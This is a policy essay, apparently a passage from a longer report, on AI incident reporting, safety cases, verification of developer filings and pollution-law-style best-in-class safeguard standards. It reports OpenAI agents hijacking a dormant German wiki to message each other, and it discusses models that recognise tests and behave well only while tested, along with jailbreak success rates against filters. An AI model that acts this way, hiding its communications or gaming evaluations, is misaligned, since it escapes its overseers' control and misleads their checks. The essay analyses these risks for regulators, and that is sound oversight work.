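Legislators can also make it less risky for developers to report honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from their reports. The EU has gone less far, making clear only that an incident report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. Danish aviation suggests that such protection can increase reporting. In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, but also confidential and largely free of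 punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase shows that controllers had been leaving incidents unreported, but not that flying became safer, and a company with a legal department may respond differently from individual controllers.

Such a promise not to punish weakens the liability that other critics want to rely on. A regulator could limit this conflict by protecting the report itself while letting victims sue over the harm with evidence they obtain elsewhere.

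### The complaint that disclosure is too weak

Other critics object that filing duties require too little. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom himself as saying the law "does a little, not enough". Kierans and colleagues cite Japan's nuclear industry as a warning. Serious safety problems persisted there before the Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance.

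These are good reasons to require more, but they don't show that requiring nothing would be better. A weak law can still do harm if it gives politicians an excuse to stop there. When Mission Local asked about the SB 1047 veto after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom's office pointed to SB 53.

### Who would have heard about Hugging Face?

California's filing rules produced no report on the most serious AI incident of the year. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. In July, Arnold and Llerena had been less certain that it fell short, though they doubted that an attack with limited costs and no injuries had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They also object to the test because officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its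 behaviour implies, until they have the information the report is meant to supply.

Even if the incident had qualified, the filing might have added little. If the deadline ran from 21 July, when OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident, California would have received a report by 5 August, and it could have contained less than OpenAI had already posted online. The New York and Illinois reporting requirements weren't yet in force.

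The EU did better, since OpenAI notified the AI Office. If the Code of Practice's limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, the deadline was 26 July. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

None of these deadlines would have required a report before OpenAI's own announcement. That seems to favour leaving disclosure to companies, but OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, two months before the announcement. It later invited outside researchers to investigate. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A regulator with the power to demand answers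 wouldn't have had to accept those terms.

Another incident that spring took even longer to become public. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other, and the public learned of this from Reuters in September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has since filed a report with the European Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report.

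GovAI recommends that developers also report near misses, including those during training and testing. Under a badly drafted rule, officials would receive too many trivial reports, and California's emergency office has said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But if a rule had covered serious warning signs, OpenAI might have reported to officials in May or June, early enough for them to ask what it was doing about its agents.

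## What must a filing contain, and can a regulator check it?

An early report helps officials only if it contains enough for them to act on. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper by Noam Kolt and nine co-authors from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, sets out what developers should report, to whom and how. It sorts the information mainly by who could safely see it.

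Only governments would get commercially sensitive material, such as details of current and planned training runs. Information on test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers, so that companies could learn from each other's mistakes. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. Reports for other developers would describe what went wrong but omit the model's architecture and training methods, and sometimes the company's name.

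The paper's list for biology shows how detailed a filing would be. Heron's developer would report how many people tested the model's skill with pathogens, what the testers knew about biology, and whether they gave Heron specialised laboratory tools. It would also report how much more help Heron gave than existing methods, and whether the developer had kept dangerous research papers out of the training data. An official could judge from these answers whether the tests were any good, but would learn almost nothing from a bare statement that Heron passed its biological evaluation.

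Legislators have since adopted some of these proposals, but not solely because of the paper. Many of the ideas were already in circulation, and the paper drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order.

| Proposal | What has become law |
|---|---|
| Report risk assessments and safeguards | Required in the EU, in most detail for companies that signed the Code; California requires a public summary at release |
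| Report serious incidents | Required in the EU and California, with New York and Illinois following |
| Report near misses | No general duty |
| Report planned training runs | Required in the US until 2025; the EU requires notice that a model will cross its computing threshold |
| Share safety information with rivals and outside experts | No general duty |
| Punish false reports | California can fine large developers up to $1 million |
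| Protect developers from liability for what they report | Proposed in Congress, not enacted |

Kolt and colleagues left open whether a date or a dangerous capability should trigger a report. Legislators have mostly chosen dates and releases. These are easier to define, but a danger like Heron's can then go unreported for months.

### From a list to an argument

A developer can answer every item on a reporting checklist and still leave a regulator unsure whether the model is safe. In a safety case, the developer has to explain how its evidence supports the conclusion that the model is safe. British nuclear and offshore oil operators have written safety cases for decades.

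The writer starts with one claim about a particular model and use, precise enough to be shown false. The writer then breaks it into smaller claims that would together make the main one true, and gives evidence for each. Finally, the writer lists what would defeat each claim, so that everyone knows when the argument no longer holds.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to this form. One section covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues there from eight claims, some with sub-claims, and lists limitations.

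This layout makes the weak points easier to find. For example, Anthropic claims only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has hidden misalignment in all its behaviour, so the conclusion depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic supports that claim partly with its alignment tests. A model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, and Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

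### A short safety case for Heron

After the May tests, Heron's developer can't make the easiest argument, that Heron doesn't know enough to be dangerous. The developer has to argue from safeguards instead. Its main claim might be that Heron, as sold through the company's own servers from 12 July, gives an untrained person no serious help with a biological weapon. The developer would need to define "serious" help, perhaps as help that raises the person's chance of success by more than a tenth over what textbooks and a search engine allow.

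With invented figures, the rest of the case might look like this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Fails if | What the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron refuses 97% of requests for help with the pathogen | 2,000 attempts by expert testers | The testers used only English, or someone finds a new trick | Repeat the test with its own experts and questions |
| A separate filter stops 98% of the dangerous answers that remain | Tests of the filter on saved answers | The filter is off, or one trick defeats both safeguards | Test the public product without warning |
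| The company quickly closes accounts that keep trying | Account records | Attackers open many accounts | Open accounts of its own and see how long they last |
| Nobody outside a small, vetted team can use Heron without the safeguards | Security audit and access records | Someone steals the weights, or an employee misuses a copy | Inspect the company, if the law allows it |

An official could find one problem in this case without testing the model. If 3% of attempts get past the refusals, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. The filter seems to solve this by letting through only 2% of the remaining answers, so that 0.06% of attempts would succeed and 50 attempts would give a 3% chance.

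But multiplying the two rates assumes the safeguards fail independently. Someone who disguises a request well enough to fool Heron may also fool the filter, so the true figure could be much closer to 78%. The regulator should ask the company to test both safeguards together.

Even that test would not reveal whether a filter later stopped working. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, as such filters are usually called. The company retroactively worsened its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Before it noticed the gap, it could have filed an honest safety case that was wrong.

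The regulator would find it hardest to check whether a few dangerous answers from a model would help an untrained person in a laboratory. Testing this requires a controlled trial with volunteers and harmless substitutes for the pathogen. Few regulators could run one themselves, so they would mostly have to examine the company's own study.

### A filing that only ticks the boxes

Heron's developer could instead write that it evaluates biological risk with industry-standard methods, applies proportionate safeguards and considers the remaining risk acceptable. These statements might all be true, but they give an official no number to test and no condition under which the company would change its mind.

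SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum quality for the answers. Bullock says xAI published a bare-bones framework, which illustrates the risk. A state official could ask xAI for more information about its models, but the company could decline.

Companies that publish a lot can still keep the legally binding part short. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules will reasonably want room to change them, but the arrangement means that Anthropic's most informative safety document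 may not be the one California can enforce.

Regular reporting can also become a formality. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that developers must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, and warns that these could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless the state analyses them. It would help if each summary briefly stated what had changed since the last quarter.

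### METR's review of Anthropic's report

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a skilled outsider can learn from a long, fairly candid filing. For the review it published on 20 October 2026, METR read only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

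METR's best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low in July. But it agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

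The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This didn't change their overall conclusion, but monitoring will matter more as models improve. A regulator that receives only the redacted report, as California does, would think better of the monitoring than METR did.

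A safety argument based on limited capability also goes out of date. It may be sound for July's models but useless for the following spring's, even if the company hasn't weakened any safeguards.

In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research, but rejected the argument for it. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

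It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator judging an unreleased model would have no such evidence, so the quality of the company's own argument matters more for internal models.

METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with models that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had much more access this time. The public saw little of what it learned, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*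 (2026).

### Who would catch a bad filing?

Heron's filing could have three faults: the testers worked only in English, the filter has been off since June, and a manager deleted the worst test results. No single method of checking would reliably find all three.

**Government tests** would probably expose the missing filter, provided that officials tested the public product and not a copy prepared for them. Testers who spoke other languages would probably find the language gap. Officials might notice that their results were worse than the company's, but they couldn't tell whether someone had deleted data or the company's testers weren't very good. Tests of the product also reveal little about how engineers use Heron inside the company.

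Tests for loss of control are less reliable. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on them. Government testers who use similar benchmarks will have the same problem.

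**A compliance auditor** of the kind Illinois will require would compare the company's records with the promises in its framework. If the framework promised a filter, the auditor should notice that it was off, and might also find the deleted results by comparing the number of tests run with the number reported. But if the framework never mentioned other languages, the English-only tests would pass the audit.

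The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to have a verifier judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Such a verifier could object to those tests even though they broke no promise. METR's reviews are the closest current example of this kind of verification. But the verifier has to make judgments where the science is weak. Cotra writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's August report is at least a partial exception, but METR's review of it supports her wider point. Three capable reviewers with an internal copy could say that the report's conclusion was probably right, but not that Anthropic had shown it was right.

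Independence is a problem for both auditors and verifiers. They may want the developer to hire them again, and even those who take no fee may depend on it for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

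Gyges is persuasive about authority. Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese for the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. The company gave up any veto over METR's analysis of risk. These terms are much better than those of the misalignment review, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

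His argument about social ties is weaker as a prediction of what METR will do, because METR has published embarrassing findings about Anthropic, including the miscounted survey. Still, a law can't rely on every verifier being as candid as METR has been. It could bar verifiers from owning a developer's shares or judging a close friend's work, and have an official assign each company's verifier.

**Penalties for false statements** matter most for the deleted results. Kolt and colleagues proposed sanctions for both negligent and deliberate misreporting, and SB 53's fines cover both. A manager who knows that the company could be fined may be less willing to delete data. But someone else has to discover the deletion first, and vague filings are hard to prosecute because a statement such as "Heron's safeguards are proportionate" is almost impossible to prove false.

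An employee might know about all three faults before anyone outside does. **Whistleblowers** can report things the records don't show, such as an instruction not to test in Chinese. SB 53 forbids retaliation, but its special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified. A safety tester at Heron's developer would clearly qualify, but a salesperson who overheard the manager might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even a protected employee can report only what she knows, and it's possible that nobody at the company knows the English-only tests missed anything.

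In Heron's case, surprise tests of the public product and an audit with access to the original test logs would together have a good chance of finding all three faults. California currently has no express power to order the tests or the audit.

### How much should stay secret?

The details that would make the filing on Heron easy to check would also help attackers and competitors. A record of the requests that defeated Heron's safeguards would let the regulator repeat the tests, but a criminal could use it as instructions. Competitors would like to know how the company trained Heron to refuse.

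California lets developers redact passages of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The company initially decides what to redact, and it has an incentive to redact anything embarrassing. Officials can't require it to show them the unredacted version.

METR's agreements with Anthropic contain a useful safeguard against redactions that hide important evidence. For the November assessments, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable aim for anyone worried about a race. The public still can't judge the missing evidence, but it can know when that evidence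 is important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carried a similar statement about redactions. A law could require every auditor to include one.

California exempts developers' internal-use summaries from its public records law. Without the exemption, competitors could request the summaries, and developers would write them more guardedly. But the exemption also weakens scrutiny by journalists, one of the few checks on compliance that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in SB 53.

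Confidential filings can also be stolen from a regulator. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's system for company filings and stole unpublished earnings figures. The commission later accused a group of traders of making more than $4 million from them. A collection of filings from every frontier developer would be worth far more than that to a foreign intelligence service, and the harm would go beyond money if the filings included working attacks on the models' safeguards.

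Kolt and colleagues list information security first among the qualities a receiving agency needs. They also suggest splitting the material between agencies, so that a biosecurity agency sees the pathogen tests and a cybersecurity agency sees the network defences. A thief would then have to break into several agencies to get everything. But no official would see the whole case, and some dangers come from a combination of problems. For example, Heron's skill with pathogens is much more worrying if its weights are also easy to steal.

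The most dangerous details could instead stay at the company. The filing would give the success rate of attacks on Heron, the number of attempts and the testers' qualifications, while the attacks would stay on a secure computer that inspectors could examine on site. Illinois will similarly let developers require auditors to read material on the developers' premises. The regulator can check such a summary only if it can inspect at short notice and the company must preserve the records.

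### Who would read the filings?

Official staffing figures are sparse. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding, innovation policy and other parts of the AI Act, so it is unclear how many can examine a model report. There seems to be no official public headcount for CAISI or for the staff who handle SB 53 at California's Office of Emergency Services. The California office has some expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, works there.

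Reading the filings wouldn't take many people. If 15 companies each sent California four summaries a year, and an official spent two weeks on each summary, that would be 120 weeks of work a year, or between two and three full-time jobs. Full safety cases would take longer. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and METR had three people write a lightweight review of just one section.

Checking the claims takes far more staff. METR has six people at Anthropic. A regulator that assigned six people to each of six companies would need 36, more than a quarter of the AI Office's total staff in 2025. The 36 would need to include biologists and security engineers, whom the companies also want to hire. Kolt and colleagues warned that governments would need significant time and talent to build this capacity.

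A regulator could use an AI model to compare each new filing with the previous one, look for missing tests and check the arithmetic. Anthropic's report already includes a review, written by its own model Claude, of the misalignment assessment. A regulator should probably use a model from a company other than the one filing, because a misaligned model would be a poor judge of its own alignment. Someone would still have to visit the company to check whether Heron's filter was on.

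## How could filings be used to set best-in-class requirements?

A regulator that has checked filings from several developers can compare them. If one company stops 99% of attempts to get help with a pathogen and another stops 80%, officials can ask the second company why it doesn't do what the first does. Under a best-in-class requirement, the second company would have to match the first.

The procedure has five steps:

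1. The regulator puts every developer's model through the same test, so that the figures in the filings are comparable.
2. It ranks the safeguards by how well they performed.
3. It checks whether the best safeguard would work on other developers' models, and at what cost.
4. It writes that level of performance into each developer's permit. Where the law requires no permit, it could make the level a minimum requirement for safety frameworks.
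5. After a fixed period it collects new filings and starts again, so that the standard rises as the industry improves.

A filing duty supplies the information for the first three steps. The fourth step requires a separate legal power, which California, for example, hasn't given its officials. US pollution regulators have had such a power since the 1970s and have used it in several ways.

### Starting from the strictest control

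Under the US Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit to build a large factory or power plant in an area with clean air, and to get one it must apply the "best available control technology". The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* defines this as an emission limit rather than a particular machine. Officials decide case by case the greatest reduction that the plant can achieve, taking energy, environmental effects and cost into account.

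The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) originally let companies work from the bottom up, proposing a level of pollution control and then explaining why anything stricter would be unreasonable. In 1986 an EPA task force reviewed several years of permits and found that this was working badly. According to *Transmittal of Background Statement on "Top-Down" Best Available Control Technology (BACT)* (Calcagni, 1989), applicants often proposed little more than the national minimum and hardly considered stricter options. State officials typically accepted these proposals with little or no analysis of their own.

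In December 1987 EPA reversed the order. An applicant now starts with the strictest control available and must adopt it unless it can show why that control isn't achievable at its plant. If it succeeds, it moves to the next strictest, and so on. It must support any claim that a control is too expensive with objective data. Calcagni, who ran EPA's air quality division, insisted that the legal standard hadn't changed and that either order could work in theory. EPA changed the order because, in practice, officials had been accepting whatever applicants submitted. An AI regulator with few staff would be at least as likely to do the same.

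A draft manual from EPA (1990) divides the review into five steps, which would carry over to the imaginary model Heron fairly easily.

| Step | For a power plant | For Heron |
|---|---|---|
| List the available controls | Include those in use abroad and in similar industries | Include other developers' filters, refusal training and account checks |
| Remove any that can't work | Give physical, chemical or engineering reasons | Show, for example, that a filter can't read Heron's output |
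| Rank the rest | By share of the pollutant removed | By share of attacks stopped |
| Weigh side effects, starting at the top | Energy, cost and other pollution | Cost, delay and refusals of legitimate questions |
| Choose the best one left | Set an emission limit | Set a maximum success rate for attacks |

Under the manual, a control counts as available once it is on commercial sale, so applicants don't have to wait for laboratory research to finish. If enough money would solve a technical difficulty, the control stays on the list and the company has to argue about cost later. Applicants must also consider combinations of controls. In one example, an electronic components manufacturer has four ways to reduce solvent fumes but eight options to consider, because some of the four work together. An applicant that accepts the top option can leave out the cost comparison, which makes the paperwork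 quicker.

EPA has traditionally not used the review to change what a company is building, so the applicant for a coal plant doesn't have to consider a gas turbine, though a state can ask it to. By analogy, an AI regulator would ask how well Heron resists requests about pathogens, but not whether the company should sell a narrower model. Developers and officials would soon disagree about training data. Leaving out dangerous research papers might be the best safeguard available, but a developer could say that this produces a different product.

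### A database of past decisions

To rank controls, an official needs to know what other plants have achieved, so EPA keeps a database of past permit decisions. According to EPA's *RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse (RBLC) Basic Information*, it has about 8,000 entries from all 50 states, covering more than 200 pollutants and 1,000 industrial processes. One search lists plants from the strictest emission rate to the weakest. Connecticut's environment department (DEEP) tells applicants to run that search and lets them attach the results to their forms. A strict permit in one state can therefore lead to strict permits in others.

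A permit may set a limit that no plant has ever met. EPA's manual lets an applicant disregard a limit if the plant it was set for was never built, or if every plant with that limit has been physically unable to meet it. For the same reason, a database of AI safeguards should record what the regulator measured as well as what each developer promised.

EPA has also neglected the database. In its own guide, EPA warns that the ranking search covers only combustion and may malfunction, and that the system "has not had ANY maintenance in 4 years!" EPA withdrew one of the programs that states used to submit decisions because it couldn't afford to rewrite it. An AI regulator would have far fewer entries to maintain, but they would go out of date much faster, because a new attack technique can make an attack success rate wrong overnight, while a result for a boiler can be useful for decades.

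### Floors for hazardous pollutants

Congress left less to officials' judgment for especially harmful pollutants such as benzene and mercury compounds. Since 1990, the Clean Air Act has required EPA to write a national standard for each industry and has set a formula for how strict each standard must be at minimum. EPA calls these minimums "floors."

The floor for a new plant is what the best-controlled similar plant achieves in practice. Under the U.S. Code, EPA sets the floor for existing plants at the average performance of the best 12% in an industry with 30 or more plants, or of the best five in a smaller industry.

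EPA must set a stricter standard than the floor if plants can achieve more at a reasonable cost, but it can't use cost as a reason to go below the floor, as the D.C. Circuit repeated in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001). This makes the formula much harder to lobby against than a case-by-case review, where every applicant can plead special circumstances.

The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years, and existing plants usually have up to three years to comply. Both periods are far too long for AI, since a developer might release several models in either one.

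Under another provision, if EPA is 18 months late with a standard, companies in that industry have to apply for individual permits. Officials then set limits equivalent to those the missing standard would have contained. A similar rule for AI would prevent developers from avoiding requirements because the agency was late.

### The EU's reference documents

European regulators compare techniques before anyone applies for a permit. The European Commission organises an exchange of information between governments, industry and environmental groups, and publishes a reference document for each industry. The document describes the techniques in use, current emissions and the candidates for "best available technique", and national authorities use it to set permit conditions.

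The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010) defines the "best" available techniques as those most effective in protecting the environment as a whole. Whether a technique is "available" depends partly on cost, but it can qualify even if nobody in the country uses it, provided the operator can reasonably get it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, publishes the rules for collecting and checking the data.

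The documents lead to a range of emission levels, and a permit must normally keep the plant within it. Local officials could choose the lenient end of the range, but a 2024 amendment requires them to set the strictest limit the plant can achieve.

A document of this kind could help the EU's AI Office. Its Code of Practice often calls for "state of the art" methods, but each company mostly decides for itself what those are. The office could describe the best methods in the model reports it receives, without naming the companies. The drawback is that the industrial documents often take years to agree, partly because the companies that will have to comply take part in the discussions.

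### What the pollution rules cost and achieved

Calcagni's memo is good evidence that the bottom-up method failed, because an agency has little reason to invent failings in its own programme. The memo can't show that the top-down method did better, because EPA had only just adopted it. It is also hard to measure how much pollution the permits have prevented, because nobody knows what each plant would have emitted under a weaker permit.

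A better-documented test of the floors is the set of standards EPA issued in late 2011 for mercury and other hazardous pollutants from coal and oil power plants. EPA estimated that the standards would cost $9.6 billion a year. By 2017 those plants' mercury emissions were 86% lower than in 2010, and EPA later concluded that its cost estimate had been billions of dollars too high. However, cheap natural gas was closing coal plants during the same years, so the standards don't account for the whole fall in emissions.

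The case suggests that strict minimum requirements can work and that regulators can overestimate their cost. But power companies could buy proven equipment from specialist suppliers, whereas AI developers have no comparable market and mostly build their own safeguards.

### Five developers take the same test

Suppose five developers sell models with roughly Heron's knowledge of pathogens. The regulator's experts attack each model 2,000 times, in several languages, with all its safeguards switched on. Heron's developer found in its own English-only tests that 3% of attempts got past the model's refusals. In the common test, 4% get past all its safeguards. The rates for the other four models are 1%, 2%, 9% and 20%.

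Under the Clean Air Act's rule for new plants, the limit for new models would be 1%, which the best developer already achieves. The limit for existing models would be the average of the best five companies, because the industry has fewer than 30. It has only five, so the limit would be the industry mean, (1 + 2 + 4 + 9 + 20) ÷ 5 = 7.2%.

| Developer | Attacks that succeed | Cut needed for a new model (limit 1%) | Cut needed for an existing model (limit 7.2%) |
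|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1% | None | None |
| Birch | 2% | 50% | None |
| Heron's developer | 4% | 75% | None |
| Damson | 9% | 89% | 20% |
| Elder | 20% | 95% | 64% |

Averaging has a perverse effect in such a small industry. If Elder had scored 40% instead of 20%, the limit would have risen to 11.2% and Damson wouldn't have had to change anything. Congress presumably had in mind larger industries, where the best five plants are a small share of the total. Frontier AI may never have 30 developers, so a legislator who copied the formula would require new models to match the best in the industry but all other models to match only the average.

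It would be better to apply the 1% limit to every model and give existing ones a few months to reach it. Congress sensibly went easier on old plants because fitting new controls to a furnace can mean rebuilding it, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can often improve a filter for every customer at once. The exception is a model whose weights are already public, because the developer can't change the copies that other people hold.

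A single limit would also remove a reason to cheat. With two limits, Damson could describe its next model as an update of the old one to get the 7.2% limit instead of the 1% limit. Air regulators face the same problem. In an example in EPA's manual, a company adds a unit that emits 80 tons a year, claims emission cuts elsewhere in the factory, and reports a net increase of 21.6 tons, below the 40 tons that would trigger a review. Officials recalculate the net increase using the factory's actual past emissions and get 72.1 tons.

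The size of the test matters too. The difference between 1% and 2% is unlikely to be luck in 2,000 attempts, where it means 20 successes versus 40, but it could easily be luck in 200, where it means two versus four. Even 20 successes in 2,000 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, so the regulator might set the limit at that rate. With a limit of 1%, Ash could fail the next test without having changed its safeguards.

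### Can anyone measure an AI safeguard?

Attack success rates are harder to compare than tons of sulphur dioxide because they depend on who attacks, for how long and what they count as a success. A developer that knows the questions can also train its model to pass. The regulator can avoid most of these problems by using its own testers and keeping the questions secret, which is why the same team tested all five developers above.

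It also has to measure how often the safeguards block legitimate users. A model that refuses every biology question would get a perfect score against attackers but be useless to a doctor. Suppose Ash's model refuses 30% of legitimate biology questions and Birch's refuses 3%. Under a formula based only on attacks, Ash would rank first, but officials carrying out a top-down review could reasonably decide that Birch's 2% is the best achievable result. China's tests for chatbots already include a limit on needless refusals.

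Best-in-class requirements are harder to set for loss of control, because there is still no settled test for it. Ranking five companies on a doubtful benchmark would produce precise results that might be meaningless.

When measuring emissions isn't practicable, pollution law lets EPA require certain equipment or working practices instead, though EPA must return to a numerical limit once that becomes feasible. The law can also use a crude measure. Coke ovens leak from many places at once, so Congress limited the share of oven doors that may leak, at first to 8%. It also told EPA to write rules on cleaning the doors, though a clean door can still leak. For AI that developers use internally, a regulator could similarly find the developer that has human experts review the largest share of its models' riskiest actions, and require the others to match it. That share would be easy to check, but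 tired reviewers might approve everything.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep models safe and secure, under close supervision, and adding specific rules as the field matures. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. This advice assumes that many safety practices are still new and that regulators know less than developers. Developers now test filters against pathogen requests thousands of times, so these assumptions hold less well for the filters than for loss of control. A regulator could therefore set a numerical standard for the filters first and rely on principles and required practices for the rest.

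### Would the best safeguard work on another model?

Ash's filter might depend on something specific to Ash's model. Refusal training is especially hard to copy, because the result depends on everything else the model has learned. A separate filter that checks questions and answers should transfer more easily, since its only input is text.

Under EPA's manual, officials decide such cases by comparing the exhaust gas at the new plant with the gas at plants that already use the control. If the gases are similar, officials presume that the control will work unless the applicant shows why it won't. For AI, officials could similarly compare the types of question users ask, the languages they use and whether the model runs on the developer's servers. They could also ask for a trial before making the limit binding.

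Developers will ask for separate categories, and a regulator should be wary of granting them. The Clean Air Act lets EPA distinguish between classes, types and sizes of plant, which is often fair. But suppose Elder is the only one of the five to publish its weights, and persuades the regulator that its model needs its own category. Elder's model would then be the best-controlled similar model, so it would set the best-in-class limit, at 20%. Elder would be right that it can't filter questions on other people's computers, but that could equally be a reason not to publish the weights of a model with this capability.

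Trade secrets are another obstacle. A power company can buy a scrubber, but Ash may refuse to sell its filter to a competitor, since it might benefit if the competitor can't meet the requirement. A limit on the success rate helps because it lets each developer find its own way to 1%, but it doesn't help a developer that can't find one. The regulator could publish a general description of Ash's method, as the EU does in its industrial documents, or make Ash license the filter for a reasonable fee. Compulsory licensing would reduce Ash's reward for inventing the next filter, so it makes sense only if the other developers have tried and failed to reach the limit themselves.

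A limit on performance also avoids a danger that pollution regulators don't face. Attackers search for weaknesses in a filter and share what they find, so if the regulator made all five developers install Ash's filter, one new trick could get past all five developers' filters at once.

### The best may still be unsafe

Ranking companies by their safeguards doesn't show whether the best safeguards are good enough, and even Ash's might not be. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. At 7.2% per attempt, the chance is about 98%.

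Congress faced the same difficulty with hazardous pollutants, so it also required EPA to consider the risk that remains within eight years of setting a standard. EPA must tighten the standard if that is necessary to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". For substances that cause cancer, it must act if the most exposed person still faces an added lifetime risk of one in a million or more. Because the revised standard is based on the remaining risk, it can be stricter than anything the industry has achieved.

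AI needs the second standard from the beginning. A law could require each model to match the best in the industry and also to stay below an absolute limit on risk. The limit would be hard to set. Toxicologists can estimate how many cancers a given dose of benzene will cause, but nobody can say with similar confidence how many dangerous answers lead to an attack. Officials would also need the power to keep all five models off the market if they all exceeded the limit, and that power belongs in a permit law.

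Without an absolute limit, a best-in-class rule could do some harm. Elder might reach 1% and tell its customers it meets the highest standard in the industry, which could make it harder to argue that 1% is too high.

### Would companies hide their improvements?

Soviet factory managers often held back output because a good year led to a higher target the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and a best-in-class rule could produce it among AI developers. If Birch finds a way to lower its success rate to 0.5%, filing the result may oblige it to stay at that level permanently.

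The brick industry has had a version of this problem. EPA set standards for brick kilns in 2003, and companies bought equipment to comply. In 2007 a court struck down the standards as too weak. When EPA wrote new ones, manufacturers complained that the equipment they had already bought now counted as the industry's best performance, which raised the minimum requirement and made the new rule more expensive to meet.

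The Clean Air Act gives some protection to plants that improve early. Under the U.S. Code, an existing plant that cuts its hazardous emissions by 90% before EPA proposes a standard can keep to that level for six years instead of meeting the new standard. A plant that already installed the best available control technology gets five years from the installation date. In large industries, the formula for existing plants also excludes those that only recently reached the lowest emission rates, so a breakthrough doesn't immediately affect the average.

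An AI regulator could give a company that improves early six months or a year (six years would be far too long) before the next stricter limit applies to it, or review its next permit application first. The exemption should cover only the new limit, so that the company still has to maintain the improvement that earned it.

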